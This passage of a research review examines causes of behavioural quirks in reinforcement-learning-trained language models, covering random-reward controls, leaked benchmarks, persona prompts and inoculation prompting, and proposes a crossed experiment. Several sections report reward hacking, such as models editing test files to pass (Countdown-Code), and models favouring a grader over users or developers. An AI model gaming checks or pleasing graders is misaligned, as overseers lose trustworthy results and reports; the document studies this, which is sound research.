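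Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, using the same model and nearly identical settings. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time. They also calculated that the ordinary part of an update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

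That last argument is weaker than it looks. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update is noise that averages zero, so over n independent updates it grows roughly with √n, while a consistent bias grows with n. A bias one-seventeenth as large as the noise in each update would therefore equal it after about 17² = 289 updates. The main runs by Shao and colleagues lasted 300 steps, with several updates in each.

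The conflicting runs are harder to explain away, but they mainly concern accuracy. Chen and colleagues did find that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Entropy should fall if clipping makes a model's common habits more common, so clipping could still explain the growth in code use even if it doesn't explain the gains in accuracy.

### Leaked test problems

If Qwen saw MATH-500 during pretraining, random rewards might make it recall the answers more often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem. As Gupta and Joshi recount, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues also found that weak and spurious rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on the 2025 AIME,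 which the models can't have seen in pretraining.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of recall inside a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to match wrong answers. They measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On MATH-500, perplexity fell for the answers but rose for the full text of problems and answers. In Llama and OLMo 2, both measures rose. The spurious reward therefore made all three models worse at predicting ordinary mathematical text, which is a mild form of erosion.

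They then copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. However, they treated a problem as leaked if the base model got it wrong and the trained model got it right. The trained model may have solved some of those problems for other reasons, such as using code more often, so the same layers could be involved in more than recall.

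Leaks can't be the whole explanation. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with random and true rewards and tested it on several kinds of problem, including the Operation, Counterfactual and Logic categories of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles in which they found no sign of leaks.

| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Before | Random rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
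| MATH-500 (probably leaked) | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Counterfactual | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 |
| Logic | 8.0 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |

Random rewards nearly doubled accuracy on Operation, where the model couldn't complete any truncated problem word for word. Leaks also wouldn't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B used more code, unless the leaked solutions contained code.

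### Model strength and identical responses

*Mirage or Method?* suggests that random rewards help when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. Chen and colleagues also favour model strength as the explanation. In their experiments, random rewards without clipping raised a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. But they note that both the distilled model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so leaked test data could still explain the gain.

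Their mathematical argument explains less than they suggest. Take a group of 16 responses of which n are correct, and subtract the group's average reward from each reward. They show that random rewards cost the correct responses an expected

n(16 − n)/16

in total, compared with true rewards. The loss is 4 when half the responses are correct and only 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model suffers less. But n(16 − n)/16 is also the entire amount that true rewards would have given the correct responses. Random rewards therefore leave them with no advantage on average, however strong the model is. This could explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

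Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of the responses matters by training two models on the same responses. The models were two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to arithmetic problems. The team then trained both checkpoints on each set for 500 updates, with the same random rewards. They repeated this 16 times.

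| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining | Midtraining | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Midtraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Midtraining | Midtraining | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more from both sets. With responses from the pretraining checkpoint, though, nearly all of its mean gain came from one run, which alone contributed (80.0 − 13.5)/16 ≈ 4.2 points. The comparison on the other set is more convincing because, even without its best run, the midtraining checkpoint gained about 12 points on average, compared with about 2 for the pretraining checkpoint.

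Within each set, both checkpoints trained on the same correct and incorrect responses with the same random rewards, so the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves. Broader differences in strength could still matter, because the midtraining checkpoint was more accurate to begin with. The problems were synthetic, so leaks are unlikely to explain the difference.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens and trained a later midtraining checkpoint that started at 20.5% accuracy. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction presumably led the model to write in a style that random updates could strengthen. A random-reward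 control for a quirk therefore needs exactly the same prompts as the main run, including any system prompt.

### Erosion in Olmo 3

Clay and colleagues tested how training on random rewards affects a model's other abilities. They trained Olmo 3 on either 10,000 mixed prompts from its own reinforcement-learning data or 100 maths prompts, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1.

With the mixed prompts, the SFT model's entropy rose sharply around step 400, and its scores on GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (following instructions) collapsed at the same time. The probability it gave to text about maths, code and instruction following also fell by similar amounts, on both training and held-out prompts. This directly demonstrates erosion, since the reward favoured no particular behaviour and the model got worse on all three benchmarks. Entropy also rose sharply in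 the base and DPO models, earlier in the base model and later in the DPO model, so each stage of post-training seems to have made the model more resistant.

The demonstration is relevant to ordinary reinforcement learning because any behaviour that the reward ignores, and that is unrelated to success, is in effect rewarded at random. But ordinary training evidently prevents most of this damage. The real Olmo 3 7B Think went through more than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a similar collapse, although its learning rate and other settings may have differed.

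The collapse also doesn't look much like a quirk. Rising entropy means the model's choices become more varied, whereas a verbal tic repeats the same choice. Erosion of this kind might produce stray words or sudden changes of language, but it doesn't explain well why a model would keep mentioning goblins. This is still a guess, because Clay and colleagues did not count quirks.

The 100 maths prompts had a very different effect.

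| Olmo 3 SFT model, random rewards on 100 maths prompts | Before (%) | Step 400 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86 | about 32 |
| MMLU | about 65 | 62 |
| IFEval | about 79 | 77 |

Entropy fell slightly, and nearly all the damage was in maths, the subject of the training prompts. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming more certain of responses it already favoured. That fits their result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improved at maths when they trained it on 100 maths prompts. It fits Olmo 3 less well, because a model that is right 86% of the time shouldn't lose most of its accuracy by becoming surer of its usual answers. Perhaps the random rewards happened to reinforce a bad habit, such as leaving out the final answer, and repeated reinforcement made it more common. Reading a few dozen of the responses might show whether this happened.

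The two sets of prompts differ in both size and breadth, so it isn't clear which difference caused the contrast. Training on 100 mixed prompts and on 10,000 maths prompts would separate the two effects.

### Using the control on a quirk

Replacing true rewards with coin tosses removes the information in the reward, but it also changes how many groups affect training. A group has no effect when all its responses receive the same reward. With 16 responses per prompt, this happens in only 0.003% of groups under coin-toss rewards. Under true rewards, a model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all 16 right in 44% of groups. The random run therefore makes many more effective updates and may drift further from the base model. A better control shuffles the true rewards within each group, which keeps the number and size of the advantages the same but breaks their link to the responses.

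If a quirk grows as much under shuffled rewards as under true ones, the information in the reward isn't needed to explain it, though erosion may not be the cause. Qwen's use of code grew under random rewards, but code was already its most common way of solving problems, so amplification is the better explanation. If clipping caused the amplification, the habit counts as a reward artifact, because clipping is part of the loss. A run with random rewards and no clipping would test for that. Erosion becomes the leading explanation if habits that were rare at the start also grow and the model loses ability in general.

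If the quirk grows only under true rewards, the reward must contribute to it, but separate ablations are needed to find the responsible term. Even the division by response length could be the cause, because it lengthens wrong answers only when they tend to receive negative advantages, as they do under true rewards but not under random ones.

A single run on random rewards is not enough for a control. Mao and colleagues trained 12 midtraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 on random rewards, and the average change in accuracy ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across checkpoints. At the checkpoint with the largest average gain, only half of the eight runs reached 59% or more. A quirk may vary just as much between runs.

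The control should also cover more than one model family. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing methods on diverse model families and using spurious rewards as a standard diagnostic control.

The quirk's growth under random rewards also doesn't prove that the true reward is neutral, because the true reward could favour the quirk too. Scoring the random run's responses with the true reward, prompt by prompt, would test for this without further training.

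## Varying the persona in the system prompt

The experiments on starting models and rewards all need new training runs, but a researcher can also test existing checkpoints by prompting them to play different characters. If a quirk belongs to the Assistant persona, it should become rarer when the model plays someone else, but it should stay about as common if reinforcement learning has instilled it regardless of character.

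Every checkpoint answers the same questions under each of these system prompts:

| System prompt | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| None | The usual reference point |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | States the default persona outright |
| A sea captain, a teenage gamer, a strict editor | Human characters, some closer to the Assistant than others |
| A ship's computer from a film | A machine that isn't the Assistant |
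| A paragraph about soil, equally long | Measures the effect of having any text there |

A quirk that fades under the human characters but survives under the ship's computer probably comes from what the model has learned about how AIs talk. If it fades just as much under the soil paragraph, the choice of character has little to do with the fading. Some chat templates insert a default system prompt when the user supplies none, so experimenters need to check the exact text that reaches the model.

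Professional roles may change very little. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. It replied that it was a language model developed in China by an Alibaba laboratory. The set should therefore include characters far from the Assistant, such as a bard or a hermit. It needs more than one of them because characters also differ in tone, which could affect a quirk just as sinister wording might have affected the power-seeking scores.

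For base models, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* replaced the system prompt with a description of someone called Alex and reworded each question to be about what Alex would do. Later checkpoints should answer in this format too.

### The interaction between checkpoint and persona

The quantity of interest is whether training changed the quirk more under one persona than another. With L for the log-odds of the quirk, which are fairer than percentage points when starting rates differ, the interaction is

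I = [L(final, captain) − L(SFT, captain)] − [L(final, default) − L(SFT, default)]

Suppose the quirk rises from 4% to 30% under the default prompt, an increase of 2.33 in log-odds, and starts at 1% under the captain. Three possible results are:

| Captain's final rate | Captain's rise in log-odds | Interaction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −2.33 | Only the Assistant's habit grew |
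| 9.4% | 2.33 | 0 | The odds grew by the same factor for both |
| 30% | 3.75 | +1.42 | The character no longer matters |

In OpenAI's case, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the interaction was close to zero. Because a reward caused this rise, an interaction near zero is not evidence of erosion.

If the prior has eroded, we should see the third result, and in many unrelated traits at once. The captain should also lose his nautical slang, for example. A reward artifact could produce any of the three results, depending on which prompts the reward applied to. The persona test is therefore better evidence of where a quirk appears than of what caused it.

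If a cell (one checkpoint under one persona) has n independent responses and x of them show the quirk, it adds 1/x + 1/(n − x) to the variance of the interaction. With 1,000 responses in each of the four cells, the standard error in the second case is about 0.38, small enough to tell the three results apart. About 70% of the variance comes from the captain's SFT cell, which has only ten responses with the quirk, so extra samples are most useful there. Responses to the same question aren't independent, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole questions. With many personas, a logistic regression with checkpoint-by-persona terms can estimate the interactions.

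### Losing a character or ignoring the prompt

A positive interaction might only mean that system prompts affect the later checkpoint less. To test for this, a researcher can put an instruction unrelated to character in the system prompt, such as "End every reply with the word 'noted'". If the later checkpoint doesn't follow this either, it has become worse at following instructions in general. If it follows this but doesn't talk like a captain, it has become less sensitive to personas in particular.

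The researcher should also check whether each response adopts the character. Lu and colleagues had a judge model sort responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role) and no role-play. If a model playing a captain talks of tides and rigging but still brings up goblins, that is good evidence that the quirk doesn't depend on the character. Looking only at responses that adopt the role can bias the comparison, because a checkpoint that is worse at role-play may adopt the role only on easy questions. The comparison should therefore use questions on which both checkpoints adopted the role.

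A model may also recognise characters it plays badly. *PersonaEval* (2025) found that QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, was significantly better than Qwen2.5 at identifying who was speaking in a dialogue. So poor role-play after reinforcement learning wouldn't prove that the model had lost its knowledge of the characters.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

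Another way to change a character is to alter the model's activations directly, which doesn't depend on its willingness to follow a prompt. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the usual method, persona vectors, in 2025. As *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes it, the model answers questions under one prompt that elicits a trait and another that suppresses it. A judge discards responses that don't show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is then

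v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

where each mean is taken over the tokens of the responses at one layer. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes pushes it towards the trait. Projecting the activations from a new response onto v gives a score for how strongly it expresses the trait. That score and a judge's reading of the text can disagree, especially if training penalized the trait in the text, so an experiment should report both.

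*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* applied persona vectors from Olmo 3 7B's pretraining to its SFT, DPO and final Instruct checkpoints. SFT weakened the vectors' effect only for impoliteness. DPO weakened the effects for "evil" and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further. This is mild evidence against blaming reinforcement learning for a loss of personas. But developers train models not to be evil, so harmless traits such as humour would be a fairer test of erosion.

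To locate the Assistant among other characters, Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, using five system prompts for each role and a shared set of 240 questions. They then averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant near the latter. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over all roles the model fully adopted.

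When Qwen was given a "debugger" persona and steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. If a quirk survives a persona prompt but disappears under steering, the model was probably not following the prompt. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, so steering should be weak enough that the model still gives ordinary answers.

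Something like the axis already exists in base models. When Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's base model over text written by the instruct version, the main directions were nearly identical in the two models. They also steered two base models along the axis taken from their instruct versions while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. Because both the text and the axis came from instruct models, these results show that the direction has a similar meaning in base models, but not that it was already their main way of distinguishing characters.

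The study didn't compare SFT or reinforcement-learning checkpoints, so it can't establish which stage moved the Assistant to the end of the axis. Olmo 3's checkpoints would allow that comparison. A researcher could plot how often a quirk appears against position on the axis at each checkpoint. The line should rise towards the Assistant's end if the quirk is tied to the Assistant, and stay flat if the quirk is equally common across characters.

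### Role-play before and after reinforcement learning

Little direct evidence shows whether reinforcement learning reduces a model's sensitivity to personas. The best comparison is in *PerMix-RLVR* by Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), who trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems in several ways. They then tested the models with 16 personas that included maths experts, a carpenter and a kindergartener. Their stability score is accuracy under the worst persona divided by accuracy under the best. They also measured how consistently each model stayed in character on PersonaGym, a role-play benchmark.

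| Further training | MATH-500 accuracy, worst to best persona (%) | Stability on MATH-500 | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6–46.0 | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| SFT on the dataset's solutions | 30.3–37.2 | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 34.0–49.6 | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with a random persona in each prompt | 41.0–48.6 | 0.818 | 3.41 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that RLVR weakens role-play, but the score fell only about 4%, from 3.19 to 3.06, and the paper gives no error estimate for these scores. SFT on the same problems lowered the score five times as much. The run in the last row is more informative because it used the same reward and algorithm as ordinary RLVR, yet the model's role-play ended up better than before training. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inevitably weaken role-play, at least in a run this small. The effect may depend mostly on whether the training prompts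 contain any characters.

The stability score can rise without the model becoming less sensitive to personas. In the ideal solution that Oh and colleagues derive for training with personas, the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor under every persona. This pushes the ratio of worst to best accuracy towards 1, even though the gap in log-odds between personas does not change. On GSM8K, the maths benchmark closest to the training data, ordinary RLVR raised the worst accuracy from 81.1% to 84.0% and the best from 84.9% to 87.6%. Stability rose from 0.956 to 0.959, while the gap in log-odds grew from 0.27 to 0.30. Both changes are probably noise. On easy coding problems, RLVR lowered stability from 0.741 to 0.721.

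The same paper has a simple model of how a reward for correct answers could remove styles that it never evaluates. If a style leads to correct answers with probability μ, ideal training multiplies its share by a number proportional to

1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)μ

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose e^(1/β) is 11, a plain style solves 80% of problems and a childlike style solves 20%. The factors are 9 and 3, so the childlike style becomes three times rarer relative to the plain one. This would look like erosion to anyone who measured only role-play, but it would be a side effect of the reward. It also predicts that a style which doesn't hurt accuracy should survive, and a researcher could test that by estimating μ for several styles before training.

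Oh and colleagues also compared finished models from different developers. A judge found Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more like a kindergartener in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen3-32B, which had gone through RLVR, more like one in 33.0%. The models differ in size, data and much else, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of RLVR. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025), which has the same weakness, found that reasoning models were generally poor at role-play and that DeepSeek's distilled models were worse at it than the models they came from. DeepSeek trained the distilled models with SFT, so their decline fits the large drop after SFT in the Llama experiment.

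*AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B at successive training stages, but it measured how well an intervention on activations could steer the model's honesty, which is only loosely related to playing a character. DPO lowered the steerability score in both branches, from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 in Instruct and from 4.2 to 1.2 in Think. The final stage lowered it further to 0.3 in Instruct but raised it to 6.4 in Think. The base model scored zero, possibly because it couldn't follow the instructions, so these figures can't be compared with the pretrained prior.

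The Llama experiment also started from an instruct model, and none of these studies counted quirks. Nobody seems to have tested each persona on each checkpoint, using a base model and the SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints trained from it.

### Inoculation prompting

The experiments so far change the persona only after training. Changing the instruction during training can alter what the model learns from the same responses. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

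They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change its behaviour everywhere. Marks and colleagues, who proposed the persona selection model, have a similar explanation in terms of character: writing insecure code makes a model look malicious unless it was asked to, in which case it is only following instructions.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a persona could serve as the instruction. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish, then trained it on answers with both habits. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts kept Spanish from spreading about as well as asking for Spanish directly, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. Linking a habit to a persona can therefore limit the habit's spread, but not reliably.

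Part of the effect may not depend on the prompt's meaning. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examined seven setups and warns that a model may tie its new behaviour to the training prompt and show less of it when that prompt is gone. The right control is a run with an irrelevant instruction that is also removed at test time. Tan and colleagues included something close to this in their insecure-code experiment. A placebo prompt with nearly the same wording, but no mention of errors in the code, didn't stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned.

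All of Tan and colleagues' experiments used SFT. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried the method under reinforcement learning in *Countdown-Code*. Their models solved number puzzles by editing a solution file, and earned a reward if a test file reported success. The models could cheat by editing the test file. After SFT on data in which about 1.2% of the examples cheated, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate above 80%. When the prompts during reinforcement learning told the model to exploit the loophole, the model almost stopped cheating once the instruction was removed. Its ability to solve the puzzles honestly fell early in training and only partly recovered.

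Reinforcement learning can therefore make a habit depend on the prompt, even when the reward favours the habit. The paper describes no control with an irrelevant instruction, so it isn't clear how much of this effect came from the instruction's meaning. Removing the cheating examples from the SFT data worked better. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and honest success reached about 78%.

Other results under reinforcement learning are mixed. Anthropic credits Azarbal and colleagues with showing that a version of the method can reduce reward hacking, while Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, cite a later study by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection. Africa and Holmes also found that the suppressed behaviour is easy to bring back. After fine-tuning with a refined version of the method, adding the training instruction to the prompt made 12% to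 32% of answers misaligned in the settings where the test was informative. A persona test should therefore include a prompt that names the quirk and compare each checkpoint's response with the base model's, since a quirk that seems absent may reappear in its usual context.

To use inoculation on a quirk, a researcher could train three copies of a checkpoint with the same reward. The training prompts would include an instruction to show the quirk for the first copy, an irrelevant instruction for the second and no added instruction for the third. If only the first copy is free of the quirk at test time, the quirk's spread depended on whether the training prompts called for it. General erosion shouldn't be so sensitive to one sentence. The instruction to show the quirk will also make it more common among the sampled responses, so the researcher should check that all three copies improve at the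 task by similar amounts.

### Split personas and grader-pleasing

If reinforcement learning can tie habits to contexts, more of it might make a model more sensitive to context. *RL creates split personas*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that a heavily trained model learns to adopt the persona most likely to earn reward in a given context. The post reports no new experiments and presents the idea as far from proven.

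In the proposed mechanism, training in a coding environment that rewards cheating pushes the model towards cheating in general and towards cheating in similar situations. Training in other environments counteracts the general change but leaves much of the specific change intact. The result is an assistant that behaves well in conversation but cheats on hard programming tasks.

The split-persona view may still hold even though goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The other environments probably did not penalize a harmless word, so nothing would have cancelled the general change. Two training runs on an open model could test this. Both would reward a verbal tic under one persona, but the first would ignore it under the others and the second would penalize it there. If the split-persona view is right, the tic should spread in the first run and stay with its persona in the second.

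The main rival view is that models learn to please whatever grades them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader and another authority, such as the user or developer, preferred. If the copies behave differently on the same task, their beliefs about the grader must be affecting their behaviour. Checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training often followed the grader over users or developers, and this tendency rose with further reinforcement learning on some coding and alignment tasks. When vigji tried to reproduce the study on Olmo 3, the effect did not appear.

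The two views overlap, because a model that wants to please graders may believe that different graders want different things, so its behaviour would also vary with context. One of the reward-seeking study's co-authors replied to the blog post that grader-pleasing doesn't explain all bad behaviour and always depends on the kind of task. The blog post's author concedes that split personas don't readily explain why models mention the grader more as training goes on, and speculates that "the grader would want this" is a convenient excuse for almost anything.

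Growing sensitivity to context is therefore not evidence for one over the other. A better test changes the model's beliefs and its context separately. The blog post describes a hypothetical model trained to give one-word answers whenever a prompt contains "banana". A researcher could train an open model this way, then fine-tune one copy on documents stating that graders now prefer long answers to such prompts, and another on documents stating that they still prefer short ones. If the first copy switches to long answers, it was following its beliefs about the grader. If both copies keep giving one-word answers, the context alone was enough to trigger the habit. The researcher would first have to ask both copies what graders prefer, because the test works only if they believe the documents.

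Erosion, split personas and optimization for a grader predict different results in the persona-by-checkpoint test. Erosion should make the prompted personas more alike across many traits as training continues. Split personas should make behaviour differ more between contexts that training rewarded differently. If models are producing whatever they predict a grader will score highly, changing the prompted persona should matter little as long as the predicted grading stays the same. The experiment therefore needs to test each persona with and without a sentence describing how the answer will be scored.

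## Combining the tests in one experiment

Each test described so far can give the same result for two different causes. For example, a quirk can grow under random rewards through either erosion or amplification. In a crossed design, researchers train several starting models under several rewards, then test the resulting checkpoints under several system prompts. This can distinguish the causes because two that produce the same result in one comparison often produce different results in another.

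The four factors require very different amounts of compute. Each combination of starting model and reward needs its own training runs, but extra checkpoints and system prompts only need more sampling.

### Order of work

The steps that need the least compute should come first because their results can make later steps unnecessary. The plan below assumes five system prompts and four saved checkpoints per run. It samples 1,000 responses from the last checkpoint under each system prompt, and 1,000 from each of the other three checkpoints under the default prompt only, for a total of 8,000 responses per run.

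| Step | Work | Training runs | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample the released base, SFT, DPO and final models under all five system prompts | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2 | Score 16 responses to each of 500 training prompts with every reward term separately | 0 | 8,000 |
| 3 | Repeat the full reinforcement learning with three seeds | 3 | 24,000 |
| 4 | Remove the main suspected term, remove all suspected terms, and use random rewards, with three seeds each | 9 | 72,000 |
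| 5 | Repeat the full and random rewards from a copy with the quirk planted and from a control copy, with three seeds each | 12 | 106,000 |
| 6 | Repeat the most informative pair of rewards in a larger model, with two seeds each | 4 | 37,000 |

That makes 28 runs and about 267,000 responses, including samples from the new starting models in steps 5 and 6. The plan takes 24 runs at the smaller size, while testing every combination of three starting models, four rewards and three seeds would take 36. If each of the 24 runs used 216 GPU-hours, as the 7B run by Liu and colleagues did, together they would use about 5,200.

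If step 1 shows that the SFT checkpoint already has the quirk as often as the final model does, the researcher should stop there and search the SFT data instead of training anything.

Step 3 matters because a released model usually comes from a single training run, and its quirk may not reappear when someone repeats that run. The repeats also show how much the quirk varies between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and built five more training sets to improve the models' accuracy. Afterwards, they changed only the random seed, and the score moved by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been interpreting. They recommend running this control before any ablations.

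The new runs should start from a checkpoint that has had no reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used older models to avoid earlier reinforcement learning, which could interact with the behaviour under study or hide it.

A run with a known reward bias, such as a small bonus for an unusual word, would also be useful. If the experiment can't detect that bias, its failure to find others is little evidence that they're absent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted several biases in rewards. Models didn't learn to exploit a bias about tone on one dataset or a bias about format on another, perhaps because those behaviours were too rare there for the model to discover in the time available.

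### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A quirk appears in 2% of the starting model's responses, and three kinds of training run change that rate as follows:

| Model | Prevalence | Log-odds | Rise from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | −3.89 | – |
| Full reward | 20% | −1.39 | 2.51 |
| One term removed | 5% | −2.94 | 0.95 |
| Random rewards | 4% | −3.18 | 0.71 |

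The full rise is 2.51, and 0.95 of it remains without the term. The share that depends on the term is therefore

(2.51 − 0.95) / 2.51 ≈ 62%

In percentage points the same calculation gives (20 − 5)/(20 − 2), or 83%, so a report of such a share has to state the scale. The share is also imprecise. If log-odds vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3, three runs of each kind give a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 80% for the share on the log-odds scale.

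The rise under random rewards is 28% of the full rise. The causes may interact, so their shares need not add up to 100%. We therefore can't conclude that the term causes 62% of the quirk, random updates cause 28%, and something else causes the remaining 10%.

Suppose a further run keeps the suspected term but makes the rest of the reward random, and the quirk reaches 5%. Adding the suspected term to an otherwise random reward then raises the log-odds by only 0.95 − 0.71 = 0.24, about 9% of the full rise. Adding it to the rest of the true reward raises them by 1.56, or 62%. Both figures are correct, and they could differ because, for example, the term rewards only correct answers and the model gives few of those until the other terms have trained it. More than half of the full rise (2.51 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.71 = 1.32) then comes from the combination, and dividing that amount between the two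 parts requires an arbitrary rule.

Now suppose the researcher also tests every model with the sea-captain system prompt:

| Model | Default prompt | Rise | Sea captain | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | – | 1% | – |
| Full reward | 20% | 2.51 | 3% | 1.12 |
| One term removed | 5% | 0.95 | 2.4% | 0.89 |
| Random rewards | 4% | 0.71 | 2% | 0.70 |

Random rewards raise the log-odds by the same amount for both characters. The suspected term adds 1.56 for the Assistant but only 0.23 for the captain. So the quirk seems to have two parts, a large one that the reward trained mainly into the Assistant and a small one that affects both characters. Only the small part looks like erosion. The next step would be to check whether unrelated quirks also grew under random rewards.

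If the captain had also reached 20% under the full reward and had stopped talking about the sea, the suspected term would still be necessary for most of the Assistant's rise, but it would also appear to damage the model's ability to play other characters.

Measuring the captain's low rates would take perhaps 5,000 responses per combination. With 1,000, the rise from 1% to 2% would have a standard error of about 0.39.

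### From results to causes

The table matches patterns of results to the four candidate causes. Several patterns fit two causes, sometimes because both are at work.

| Before reinforcement learning | Across rewards and starting models | Across personas and unrelated traits | Causes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the base, common after SFT | Little change in any run | Other traits stay stable | SFT imprint |
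| Very rare in base and SFT models | Grows only with the suspected term | Depends on where the reward applied | Reward artifact |
| Noticeable in the base | Grows only with the suspected term, from every starting rate | Depends on where the reward applied | Reward artifact and amplification |
| Absent from the base, noticeable after SFT | Grows only with the suspected term | Depends on where the reward applied | SFT imprint and reward artifact |
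| Noticeable in the base | Grows under true and random rewards, but not without clipping | Rare, unrelated traits don't grow | Amplification and reward artifact (through the loss) |
| Rare in the base | Grows under every reward as the model drifts, even in the control copy | Many traits grow and characters become alike | Prior erosion |
| Rare in the base | Grows only with one reward term | Many traits grow and characters become alike | Prior erosion and reward artifact |

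In the invented example, the large part fits a reward artifact. The small part could be amplification or early erosion, and a rise from 2% to 4% is too small to tell which.

Growth without any reward advantage is especially hard to interpret. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) produced it deliberately in Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. The models predicted the next letter in a stream, and GRPO rewarded any letter from the right group equally. Without a KL penalty, the models' existing preferences among these letters became ten to twenty times as strong in log-odds. With a penalty of at least 0.3, the preferences first grew and then returned to the base model's values within 1,000 steps.

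This agrees with the ideal solution under a KL penalty, in which equally rewarded responses keep their starting odds. Runs with a KL penalty can therefore help separate a neutral quirk from one that the reward favours. If the quirk returns to its starting odds while the task score holds, the reward probably didn't favour it. A penalty also limits erosion, so these runs can't separate erosion from amplification. They may also need to be long. At a penalty strength of 0.04, which *DeepSeekMath* used, the one run that Li and colleagues continued took up to 10,000 steps to return.

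The same study suggests that a change in a model's choices is not enough to establish erosion, because the model may retain information it has mostly stopped using. In small transformers trained on synthetic sequences, Li and colleagues tested whether information that the reward ignored was still readable in the activations and whether the model's choices still depended on it. After SFT, the part of this information relevant to predicting the next token was 98% as readable as before, but the ignored information affected the choices only 15% as strongly. The models lost ignored information almost completely only with strong weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero) over 50,000 steps.

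### Published experiments that cross two factors

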